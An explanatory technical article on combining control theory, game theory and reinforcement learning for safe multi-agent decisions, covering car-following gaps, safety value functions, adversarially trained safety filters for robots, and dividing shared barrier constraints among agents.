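# Combining control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning for safe multi-agent decisions

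## The decision problem and what each field contributes

Safe multi-agent decision-making is the area of robotics and artificial intelligence that studies machines sharing a space with other agents, human or artificial. Each machine has its own task, such as merging into traffic or carrying a box across a warehouse, and must do it without hitting anyone. It acts at the same time as the other agents and cannot observe their goals.

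Researchers build mostly on three fields. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, supplies constraints that hold at every moment. Game theory describes how agents respond to one another when each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a rule of behaviour by trial and error using a numerical reward, and researchers use it when a problem is too large to solve exactly. Beliefs about the other agents connect the three fields. A belief here is a set of probabilities over things nobody can observe, such as where a pedestrian wants to go.

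The ideas behind these methods are much older than their combination. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium. In 1952 Gérard Debreu studied games in which one player's choice restricts another's options, and in 1965 J. B. Rosen studied games with constraints that all players share, as *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) recounts. Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 added a state that changes as the agents play. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2008) described a rapidly expanding field that already borrowed heavily from game theory. Learning methods with proofs covering both safety and equilibrium mostly date from 2024 onwards.

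### Two cars and a gap

Two cars drive one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/2a$ before it stops. The follower can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m. If the leader might brake at 8 m/s², it could stop in 25 m, so the follower must start at least 15 m behind. If the leader never brakes harder than 5 m/s², it also travels at least 40 m before stopping, and the follower needs no gap.

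These figures ignore reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derive the full formula for the smallest safe gap:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration before it reacts, $a_r$ is the braking the rear car can count on, $a_f$ is the front car's hardest braking, and the bracket sets negative values to zero. With $\rho = 0$ the formula gives the 15 m and 0 m above. Half a second of delay at constant speed adds 10 m to each.

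Now suppose the gap is 10 m. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower hits it at about 7 m/s even if both brake at the same instant. If the leader never brakes harder than 5 m/s², 10 m is ample. The threshold is about 6.7 m/s². The follower can't tell from the two cars' positions and speeds whether the leader can brake harder than that, so whether it judges the gap safe depends on what it believes about the leader. If the leader can brake harder, the follower can no longer ensure that it avoids a collision, though it may still drop back unharmed if the leader happens not to brake.

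### The model

The standard formal description is a Markov game, which many authors call a stochastic game: several agents act repeatedly, their joint actions change a shared state, and each receives rewards. When each agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives its definition as a list of nine items. Safety adds a tenth, the margin $g_i$:

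$$G = (\mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}_i\}, \{\mathcal{O}_i\}, T, Z, \{R_i\}, \gamma, b_0, \{g_i\})$$

| Part | Symbol | In the two-car example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | $\mathcal{N} = \{1,\dots,n\}$ | Leader and follower |
| States | $s \in \mathcal{S}$ | Both positions and speeds |
| Actions | $a_i \in \mathcal{A}_i$ | Braking or accelerating |
| Dynamics | $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of next state $s'$ after joint action $a$ | The laws of motion |
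| Observations | $o_i \in \mathcal{O}_i$, with joint probability $Z(o \mid s', a)$ | Radar readings, brake lights |
| Rewards | $R_i$, with discount $\gamma$ on later ones | Progress, comfort |
| Starting distribution | $b_0$ | Where and how fast the cars begin |
| Safety margin | $g_i(s)$, negative in a failure | Gap between bumpers |

Several safety requirements can be combined into one margin by setting $g_i$ to the smallest of their individual margins. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, do this for two four-legged robots that race to reach each other's end of a small field. One margin covers what a robot can violate alone, by falling or leaving the field, and another covers the distance between the two robots. The distance requirement makes safety a joint matter, because no agent can check it from its own state alone. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023),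 in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, write it as $\|p_i - p_j\| > r_s$, a minimum distance between the positions of every pair of agents. Since a collision puts both robots in violation, Wu and colleagues also need a rule to assign fault, and under theirs the robot that was closing faster loses.

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Under partial observation, it has to use the agent's whole history of observations and actions, $h_i^t$, so $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i^t)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. A lone agent can compress its history into a belief over the state without loss. Garrido-Merchán explains that such a belief is not enough when there are two agents, because the second agent's next action depends on observations that the first never received. Each agent then needs a belief about the other's history, and about the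 other's belief about its own history, and so on without end.

In a small example, two rescuers each get a private signal, correct with probability 0.8, about which of two doors hides a victim. As a pair, they score 10 if both enter the right door, lose 10 if both enter the wrong one, and incur a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, each should follow its own signal, for an expected score of 5.36. With a penalty of 20 and equally accurate signals, following them yields −0.4, so the pair does better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0.

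Most practical work ends the regress by giving the other agent a type, a single hidden characteristic $\theta$ over which the first agent holds a belief $b(\theta)$. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) lists destination, semantic class (such as pedestrian or Segway rider) and willingness to cooperate as possible types. In the braking example, the leader's type is its maximum deceleration, either 5 or 8 m/s², and the follower updates $b(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule as it watches the leader drive. This drastic simplification leaves out what the leader believes about the follower, and it works only if the true type is among those the follower considers.

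### Equilibrium, with and without shared constraints

Write $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the expected discounted reward of agent $i$ when it uses $\pi_i$ and the others use $\pi_{-i}$. A set of policies $\pi^\star$ is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i^\star, \pi_{-i}^\star) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^\star) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i.$$

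How much an equilibrium guarantees depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and an equilibrium policy secures the value of the game against any opponent. Driving is a general-sum game, because both drivers want to avoid a crash and each may want to go first. In such games an equilibrium guarantees much less, even if the agents' interests coincide entirely. Suppose two agents each earn $K$ if both choose option 1, earn nothing if both choose option 0, and incur a loss if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium however large $K$ is, because an agent that switches alone incurs the loss.

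When agents have types, a Bayes–Nash equilibrium requires each agent to respond best for every type it might have, given its beliefs about the others' types. The equilibrium can change when only those beliefs change. In a market-entry game that Garrido-Merchán works through, where both strong and weak firms enter, the incumbent fights if it believes the chance that the entrant is strong is below 1/3, and makes room for the entrant otherwise.

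Safety constraints that agents share need one more change. The leader's braking limits which plans the follower can choose without a crash, so the set of permitted policies itself depends on the other agent. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which agents may deviate only to policies that respect the shared constraints:

$$\pi_i^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi_i \in \Pi_i(\pi_{-i}^\star)} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^\star)$$

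where $\Pi_i(\pi_{-i}^\star)$ contains the policies still open to agent $i$. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) models a person and a robot in this way, with distance and obstacle constraints that bind both. Rosen's 1965 result guarantees that such equilibria exist under a concavity condition on each player's payoff. Finding one is another matter: *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* notes that without further structure the computation is intractable even for two players. The definition also leaves open who should give way. If the leader's policy forces the follower to brake hard over and over, the pair may still be in equilibrium.

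### Limits on every step and limits on the average

RL researchers commonly express safety as an expected-cost constraint, a limit on the average total of violations over an episode. The model behind it is the constrained Markov decision process. With a cost $c$ for each violation and a budget $d$, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

A state-wise constraint requires $g(s_t) \ge 0$ at every time step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. A single release anywhere else violates the constraint, however many safe releases the robot has made. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) stresses that a state-wise constraint must hold in each individual run, whereas a constraint on the expectation need only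 hold on average across runs.

A budget of 0.01 collisions per trip permits about 100 collisions in 10,000 trips. Suppose that one leader in a hundred can brake at 8 m/s², that the rest can brake at only 5 m/s², and that every leader brakes to its limit once per trip. A follower that keeps 10 m behind every leader then collides on the 1% of its trips that have a hard-braking leader. It meets the budget exactly, even though its 10 m gap makes a collision certain on each of those trips.

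The average also holds only for a particular mix of opponents. Wu and colleagues point out that a policy that stays within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against new ones. On a road where three leaders in a hundred brake hard, the same follower has 300 collisions in 10,000 trips.

Setting the budget to zero would in theory rule out violations, since non-negative costs average zero only if violations have probability zero. However, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that zero or negative bounds can ruin the reward. As a compromise, they describe a probabilistic constraint, which requires the total cost to stay below its bound with at least a chosen probability. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises a further objection for teams: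 the multi-agent form of the expected-cost problem requires policies that depend on the joint state, which an agent with only its own sensors does not have.

A state can satisfy a state-wise constraint now even though no joint policy can keep satisfying it from there. Li and Azizan (2024) call this difficulty feasibility in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*. The same problem arises in the 10 m gap example, where the other agent is an opponent instead of a teammate. The bumpers are not touching, so the margin is positive, but if the leader brakes hard to a stop, the follower cannot brake hard enough to avoid a collision. A designer therefore has to keep the system inside a smaller region, the controlled invariant set or safe set, from which some policy can keep it safe indefinitely. Control theorists find that region with a safety value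 function.

### What each field leaves open

Control theory gives the 15 m figure only once someone has set 8 m/s² as the limit on the leader's braking. Without a limit, the formula treats the car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap grows to 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject leaving the braking unbounded because normal traffic could not flow, and they want regulators to set the limits. Absolute safety is impossible in any case, because a car with others close on every side cannot ensure that none of them drives into it. The engineering association IEEE has since published a standard, 2846-2022, with a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. It includes an explicit warning that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

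Game theory could in principle replace the assumed bound with a prediction. The follower could work out when the leader would brake hard, but only if it knew the leader's rewards for comfort and progress. A follower that wrongly assumes the leader cares most about a smooth ride will compute an equilibrium with gentle braking and close the gap, which could cause a crash even if the calculation is correct.

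RL helps with problems that are too large to solve exactly. Each robot in Wu and colleagues' work receives 62 numbers at every step, and a grid with ten values for each number would have $10^{62}$ cells. Exact planning for a team under partial observation is also NEXP-complete, so no exact method can have a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

RL lacks assurance that the learned policy will be safe. The reward may favour speed over safety, and training is less stable when several agents learn at once. Buşoniu and colleagues explain that most convergence results for a single learner no longer hold when other agents are also learning. Garg and colleagues compare families of methods and report that unconstrained multi-agent RL has no safety guarantee in theory or in practice, while constrained multi-agent RL has one only in theory. They report that shielding,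 which places a safety check between the policy and the machine, has a guarantee in both theory and practice but requires known dynamics.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A **worst-case** guarantee covers every action the other agent might take within an assumed set. The 15 m gap provides this kind of guarantee, as do the safety filters and barrier functions of control theory when their conditions hold exactly. The guarantee doesn't apply outside the assumed set. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. Widening the set reduces performance. Hu describes robots that become too defensive to do their task when the designer lets the opponent do anything it physically can.

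An **equilibrium** guarantees that no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Wu and colleagues prove that if a perfect safety filter screens each racing robot's actions, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. An opponent that stays safe therefore cannot exploit either robot. The safety in this theorem comes from the perfect filters rather than the equilibrium. With learned, imperfect filters, the robots avoided violations in 90.0% of simulated episodes.

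An expected-cost constraint gives an **average** guarantee if the policy actually satisfies it. This guarantee suits costs that add up, such as energy or wear, far better than collisions.

A **statistical** guarantee comes from testing a finished system. Suppose $N$ runs from independently drawn starting states produce $k$ failures. Hu uses a result by Lin and Bansal: if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta,$$

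then with confidence at least $1-\beta$ the chance of failure is no more than $\epsilon$. To support a failure rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence, a tester needs 688 runs without a single failure. The claim extends only to starting states and opponents like those in the test, and it becomes very expensive for rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a target of one fatality per billion hours would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving to check, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving them again.

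## Finding the states that are safe against any opponent

Control theorists find a machine's safe states by treating the problem as a game between two players. The controller steers the machine. The opponent aims only to cause a failure, and chooses everything the controller doesn't, such as another agent's actions, the wind or the errors in the model. A state is safe if the controller can avoid failure from there whatever the opponent does. This calculation is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

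*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) traces the idea to Rufus Isaacs, who worked on pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs showed how to replace the two outcomes of such a game, capture or escape, with a number, the closest the pursuer ever gets to the evader. The pursuer tries to minimize this distance and the evader tries to maximize it. Strategies that are optimal for the distance are also optimal in the original game, and the distance measures how narrow an escape was.

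### The Isaacs equation

For a machine with a safety margin $g$, the number at stake is the smallest margin over all future time. The safety value function $V(x)$ gives that number when both players play as well as possible from state $x$. In discrete time it satisfies the Isaacs equation:

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}$$

Here $u$ is the controller's action, $d$ is the opponent's, and $f(x,u,d)$ is the next state. $V(f(x,u,d))$ is the margin the controller can maintain from that state onwards. For each $u$, the opponent picks the $d$ that makes this value lowest, and the controller picks the $u$ for which that lowest value is highest. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the result and the present margin, because a collision now is a failure whatever happens later. Ordinary RL adds up rewards, so a comfortable margin later could offset an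 earlier crash.

The order of the maximum and the minimum lets the opponent choose its action after seeing the controller's, an advantage few real agents have. A controller that wins under these rules also wins against an agent that must act at the same time. The game is defined as zero-sum, even when the real opponent is a pedestrian who also wants to avoid a collision.

Suppose a cart rolls along a track towards a wall, and a robot behind it may push it. The state consists of the gap, which is the number of free cells ahead of the cart, and the cart's speed in cells per step. At each step, the gap shrinks by the current speed. Then the brakes reduce the speed by 0, 1 or 2, and the push increases it by 0 or 1. The speed always stays between 0 and 3. The margin is the gap, and a negative gap means that the cart has hit the wall.

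The calculation starts with $V_0 = g$, and each pass through the equation looks one step further ahead. With four free cells, it gives:

| Steps ahead | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

At speed 3, the cart covers three cells in the first step, leaving a gap of 1. Full braking against a full push reduces its speed to 2. It then covers two more cells, which brings the gap to −1, and one more at speed 1, which brings it to −2. Further passes don't change the value. In general, the value is the gap minus 0, 1, 3 or 6 cells for speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively. A cart at speed 3 therefore needs six free cells, though four would be enough if nobody pushed.

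The maximal safe set contains every state with $V(x) \ge 0$. It excludes the state where the cart has four free cells and speed 3, because the cart hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time against the hardest push. The same calculation gives a fallback policy, which in each state takes the action that achieves the maximum in the equation. From any state in the safe set, this policy keeps the cart safe against every permitted sequence of pushes.

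### Turning the value into a filter

The fallback policy alone can't do useful work, because a cart that always brakes never delivers anything. A safety filter lets a separate task policy drive and overrides it only when needed. Hsu, Hu and Fisac describe every such filter as a combination of a fallback policy, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and a rule for intervening. The monitor approves an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If the machine starts in an approved state and the filter rejects every action that fails the check, the machine stays safe by induction. The fallback policy may never run, because the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

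A switching filter applies the task policy's action if the worst next state has a value of at least zero, and the fallback action otherwise. With an exact value function, it is the least restrictive filter possible. But it can produce very jerky motion, which Hsu, Hu and Fisac call chatter, because the filter repeatedly overrides a task policy that keeps heading for the boundary of the safe set.

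An optimizing filter looks for the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies a condition on the next state. The usual condition comes from a control barrier function $h$, a function of the state whose permitted rate of decrease is limited so that the system never leaves the safe set:

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{d}\, h\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge \beta\big(h(x)\big)$$

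The function $\beta$ sets how much of the current value must remain after one step. The safety value function can itself serve as $h$. Suppose that it does, that half the value must remain, that the task policy never brakes, and that the robot behind pushes as hard as it can at every step. From six free cells and speed 1, the two filters brake as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
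|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching filter | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Optimizing filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first step, the state has value 5. Without braking, the worst next state has five free cells and speed 2, which gives it value 2. The switching filter allows this because 2 is not negative. The optimizing filter requires at least 2.5, so it brakes lightly. In later steps, the switching filter alternates between no braking and full braking until the cart stands right against the wall. The optimizing filter gives a smoother ride and stops the cart one cell from the wall, but it intervenes earlier.

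Engineers often design $h$ by hand, without computing $V$. If the action affects the dynamics linearly, the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program at each step, which is fast. Finding a valid $h$ is much harder. Hsu, Hu and Fisac report that the known methods work only for restricted classes of systems and scale badly to machines with many dimensions or environments with many agents. The $h$ that a designer finds usually protects only part of the maximal safe set.

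The third approach is to simulate ahead. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the simulated machine reaches a set of states already known to be safe, such as standing still. This requires no value function. For example, a robot exploring an unmapped building can use braking as its fallback and reject any action that would leave it unable to stop within the space its sensors have confirmed to be free. If the fallback is poor, the filter will interfere often, because it will treat many recoverable states as unrecoverable. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such designs by the set of states in which each does not interfere with the task policy.

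A single simulated run assumes that the model is exact. To account for disturbances, the filter has to compute a forward-reachable set for each future moment, which contains every state the machine could be in at that moment. It accepts an action only if none of these sets includes a failure state and the last one lies inside the known safe set.

### Beyond six dimensions

Computers traditionally solve the Isaacs equation on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) solved it for a simulated race car with five state variables (two for position and one each for speed, heading and steering angle). Their grid had about 91 million values, or roughly 39 points per variable, and took up 0.7 GB. At the same resolution, a sixth variable would increase the memory needed to about 27 GB, and a seventh to more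 than a terabyte. Hsu, Hu and Fisac put the practical limit at six continuous variables, while a four-legged robot has 36.

A neural network can replace the grid, but the Isaacs equation is hard to learn because it has more than one solution. For example, the constant function $V = -100$ satisfies it everywhere if no margin is below −100. Grid methods avoid this false solution by starting from $V_0 = g$, but a network starts from arbitrary values and could converge to a wrong solution.

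The remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

This turns the equation into a contraction. If two guesses for $V$ differ by at most $e$ in any state, they differ by at most $\gamma e$ after one pass, because taking maxima and minima can't widen the difference and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. Repeated passes therefore take any starting guess to the same solution. For the cart at rest with four free cells, the correct value is 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a guess of −100 everywhere becomes $0.4 - 90 = -89.6$ after one pass, so the error falls from 104 to 93.6, a drop of exactly 10%.

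The discount also distorts the answer by giving extra weight to the present margin. The cart with four free cells and speed 3 has a true value of −2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value is about −1.05, which still has the right sign. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it is about 1.9, so the cart looks safe even though it can't be saved from a determined pusher. The discounted solution approaches the original one as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so designers need $\gamma$ close to 1.

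Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced this form in 2019 for a controller without an opponent, and applied it to systems with up to 18 dimensions. The learner needs only a simulator that returns the next state, not the equations of motion, and it can learn from the margin even when nothing goes wrong. Hsu, Hu and Fisac contrast this with methods that learn only from whether a failure occurred, which converge slowly because that signal is sparse.

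### Training an adversary against the controller

Adding the opponent back means solving for the worst $d$ in every state, which is as hard as finding the best $u$. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac train a second policy to do it. ISAACS uses three neural networks. A critic estimates $Q(x,u,d)$, the safety value after both actions. The controller's policy learns to raise this estimate and the adversary's policy learns to lower it. From each simulated step, the critic learns to match the target

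$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma \min\{\, g(x'),\ Q(x',u',d') \,\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state and $u'$ and $d'$ are the actions that the two policies choose there. The adversary gets more updates than the controller, so that it stays close to a best reply. ISAACS also keeps a leaderboard of earlier policies from both sides. Each new episode draws an adversary from the leaderboard, with more successful ones more likely to come up, to stop the controller from specializing against a single opponent.

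The race car model had only five dimensions, so the result could be compared with the grid solution. On a road with obstacles, the learned controller was far more robust to worst-case disturbances than controllers trained without disturbances or with random ones. Training with random disturbances prepares a controller for average conditions, which are very different from those a worst-case opponent creates.

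The learned critic was less reliable, with a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. The controller also failed from 10.4% of the states in which the exact solution could have kept the car safe. A non-negative value proves that the controller can win when $V$ is exact, but is only an estimate when $V$ is learned. The network could be wrong in a state that the training runs rarely visited, and no one could detect the error from the value alone.

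To see how much this matters for a filter, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac selected 395 starting states from which the learned controller was known to survive the exact worst-case adversary but the task policy alone was not safe. They attacked three filters with that adversary. The first relied on the sign of the learned critic and kept 94% of the runs safe. The second simulated the learned controller against the learned adversary and kept 99% safe. The third simulated the learned controller but checked the forward-reachable set for every permitted disturbance, and it kept every run safe when it looked 50 steps (five seconds) ahead.

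The 99% filter's weakness is its simulated adversary. A poor simulated controller only makes the filter intervene too often, but a poor simulated adversary may make it approve an action that a better adversary would exploit. In 12% of the states where the learned controller loses to the true worst case, it survived in simulation against the learned adversary. Duy Nguyen and colleagues later developed this approach for walking robots and called it a gameplay filter. It can run wherever a simulator runs faster than real time, which makes it practical for machines far too complex to analyze on a grid.

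Checking every disturbance restores a worst-case guarantee without relying on either network. The guarantee covers only a limited time unless the simulated run ends in a set already known to be safe. The method also uses a linear approximation of the car's dynamics, so the researchers enlarged the disturbance bound by 5% to cover the approximation error. The calculation needs equations that a legged-robot simulator doesn't supply if it only returns the next state. The critic's 94% could also improve, since requiring a value of at least 0.05 instead of zero removed all failures in the test. But someone has to tune that threshold, and there is no proof that it ensures safety.

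### Making the training converge

When two opposed policies are trained at once, small gradient steps can move them away from the solution, which does not happen when training a single policy. Suppose the controller picks a number $u$ to maximize $J = \tfrac12 u^2 + ud + \tfrac14 d^2$, and the adversary picks $d$ to minimize it. The adversary's best reply is $d = -2u$, which leaves $J = -\tfrac12 u^2$, so the controller should choose $u = 0$. If both follow their own gradients in small steps at the same rate, they spiral away from the solution $u = d = 0$. They converge to it if the adversary's learning rate is more than twice the controller's.

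Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) build on this effect in *MAGICS*. They give the adversary a higher learning rate and adjust the critic's updates to allow for how both policies will respond when the critic changes. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The equilibrium is also only local, so no small change to the adversary's policy makes it more harmful, but a completely different attack might do more harm.

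In a pendulum game where the adversary tries to knock the pendulum over, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of its games against the MAGICS adversary, compared with 59.6% for a baseline controller trained with equal learning rates. With a stronger underlying learning algorithm, the win rates were closer, at 66.5% and 61.25%. The critic's adjustment multiplied the computation for each training step by about 5.5 with the first algorithm and 1.8 with the second, where the researchers used an approximation.

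Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on a real four-legged robot while a person tugged at it. Both the MAGICS and ISAACS policies had been trained in simulation with forces of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS policy kept the robot upright for the full 25 seconds under tugs that peaked above 120 newtons, while the robot fell under the ISAACS policy at a lower peak force. The person's tugs differed between the two tests, so the result is weak evidence about which policy is better. It does show that the MAGICS policy withstood forces well above its training limit, where even an exact solution would not have guaranteed safety.

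### Learned barrier functions

The robot in the tugging test used a filter that acts on the safety value. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, combine adversarial training with the smoother optimizing filter. They prove that the exact safety value function is a valid control barrier function on the whole maximal safe set, even with disturbances. Their filter then picks the action closest to the task policy's choice that satisfies

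$$\min_{d}\, Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big), \qquad \beta(r) \le r \ \text{ for } r \ge 0.$$

The fallback action keeps the worst-case $Q$ at $V(x)$, which is at least $\beta(V(x))$, so the filter always has at least one permitted action. Any permitted action leads to a state whose value is at least $\beta(V(x)) \ge 0$, so the machine stays in the safe set and the same argument applies at the next state. Because $Q$ already includes the effect of the actions, the filter can run without the equations of motion.

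Finding the worst $d$ at every step would still be too slow, so a neural adversary supplies it. The adversary from the original training isn't good enough, because it learned to beat one particular controller and the filter may choose actions that controller never would. Therefore, Oh and colleagues train a second adversary against actions from many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs.

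The first test used a pendulum with two state variables, for which the exact safe set could be computed on a grid. The learned safe set nearly matched the exact one and was much larger than the sets from two hand-designed functions. Filters built from the learned set and the two hand-designed functions each kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs against a worst-case disturbance computed for that filter. Passing these runs does not prove that a filter is valid, because one of the hand-designed functions was not a valid barrier function under the motor's limits.

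The harder test was a simulated quadruped with 36 state variables, which had to walk while an adversary pushed its body with up to 50 newtons. The robot failed if a corner of its torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials, it avoided failure in 16% without a filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the learned barrier function. The switching filter intervened only at the last moment, when small errors in the learned value mattered most, and its chatter often kept the robot from making much progress.

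Fifty runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate against this adversary is below about 6%. The test also favours the barrier filter, which predicts each push using the same learned adversary that delivers it. An opponent that pushes differently could cause failures that this one doesn't. The proof for the neural version shows that the filter's condition holds for policies similar to the learned adversary if that adversary is the worst among them, but not necessarily for every permitted disturbance. The proof also assumes that the learned values are correct.

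Wu and colleagues use MAGICS to train the filters for the four-legged robots in their touchdown game, and they apply the filters with this barrier condition. The opponent in that game is another robot instead of an external force. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) moves the adversarial training inside a world model, a neural network trained to predict how a situation develops. The adversary disturbs the predicted next state, and training cuts off any simulated run that moves too far from the data used to train the world model. This adds another possible source of error, since the controller now trains on the world model's predictions.

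### Conservatism and the frozen robot

Even an exact solution can be useless if the opponent is too strong. If the robot behind the cart can push with a force of up to 2, the most the cart's brakes can exert, a moving cart can't slow down against the hardest push and will hit the wall from any distance. The cart is then safe only when standing still with its brakes fully on, so the filter keeps it safe by never letting it move.

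Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu, Hu and Fisac give examples from early social robots and from prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. In the Isaacs equation, the opponent can take any permitted action at any moment, with no time limit. A car must therefore plan as if a pedestrian who could physically step in front of it will do so at the worst time. When several people are nearby, the worst case also includes all of them acting together against the robot.

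One remedy is to assume the opponent has fewer actions available. Traffic rules can justify ignoring some manoeuvres, and a filter can narrow the set further using observations of how a particular person behaves. Hsu, Hu and Fisac caution that such adaptive filters usually lose their guarantee of permanent safety without further assumptions about people. Filters based on probabilities can also fail when someone does something the robot had predicted to be very unlikely.

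The standard calculation is also too cautious because it treats the robot's uncertainty as fixed. A car might learn within a second whether a pedestrian intends to cross, but the calculation assumes the car will never find out. Hu includes the robot's belief in the state so that the safety calculation can account for future observations.

### Filters for language-model agents

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, propose extending the safety filter to conversations between people and AI systems. In their hypothetical example, a person might follow an assistant's advice and put an unsuitable bowl in a microwave. A filter would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the person reads it.

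Here, the action is the assistant's message, and the opponent's action is the person's response. The state must describe the conversation and the person's situation, and failure is harm that results from the advice. As with the cart, the aim is to act while failure is still avoidable. A message that looks harmless on its own can still lead to a situation in which no later message can prevent the harm.

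The cart's margin was a count of free cells, and its dynamics could be written in one line. A conversation has no obvious measure of distance from harm, and it is far harder to predict what people will do with advice than how a cart will roll. The worst-case assumption is also a problem, because a sufficiently perverse reader could misuse almost any message. A filter that allowed for every possible response might therefore rule out everything the assistant could say.

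## Dividing a shared safety constraint among agents

The worst-case calculation treats every other agent as an opponent. Robots in the same warehouse fleet can be less cautious, because their designer can give each robot a share of the responsibility for keeping them apart. The designer has to choose the size of each share and make sure that the shares together keep the whole group safe.

### The barrier condition

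In continuous time, the filter limits the rate at which a control barrier function $h$, which is at least zero in safe states, may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

If $h$ always fell as fast as this condition allows, it would follow the curve $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero without reaching it. Any slower fall keeps $h$ above that curve, so a system that starts safe stays safe. A larger $\alpha$ lets the agents approach each other faster.

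With two agents, the rate of change depends on both actions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. In the filter of Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, both agents solve the same problem, which changes their proposed actions as little as possible:

$$\min_{u_1,u_2}\ \|u_1-u_1^{\text{task}}\|^2+\|u_2-u_2^{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,u_1,u_2)\ \ge\ -\alpha h(x)$$

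Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, so the left side of the constraint is $\dot h$ by the chain rule. If the actions enter $f$ linearly, the problem is again a quadratic program (a squared cost with linear constraints). Each agent then carries out its own half of the solution. They get the same solution only if each knows what the other proposed.

Suppose two robots on a straight track are 3 m apart and must stay at least 2 m apart. The margin $h$, which is the distance minus 2 m, is then 1 m. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robots may close the gap at a combined rate of at most 1 m/s. If one drives toward the other at 2 m/s, the other must retreat at 1 m/s or faster.

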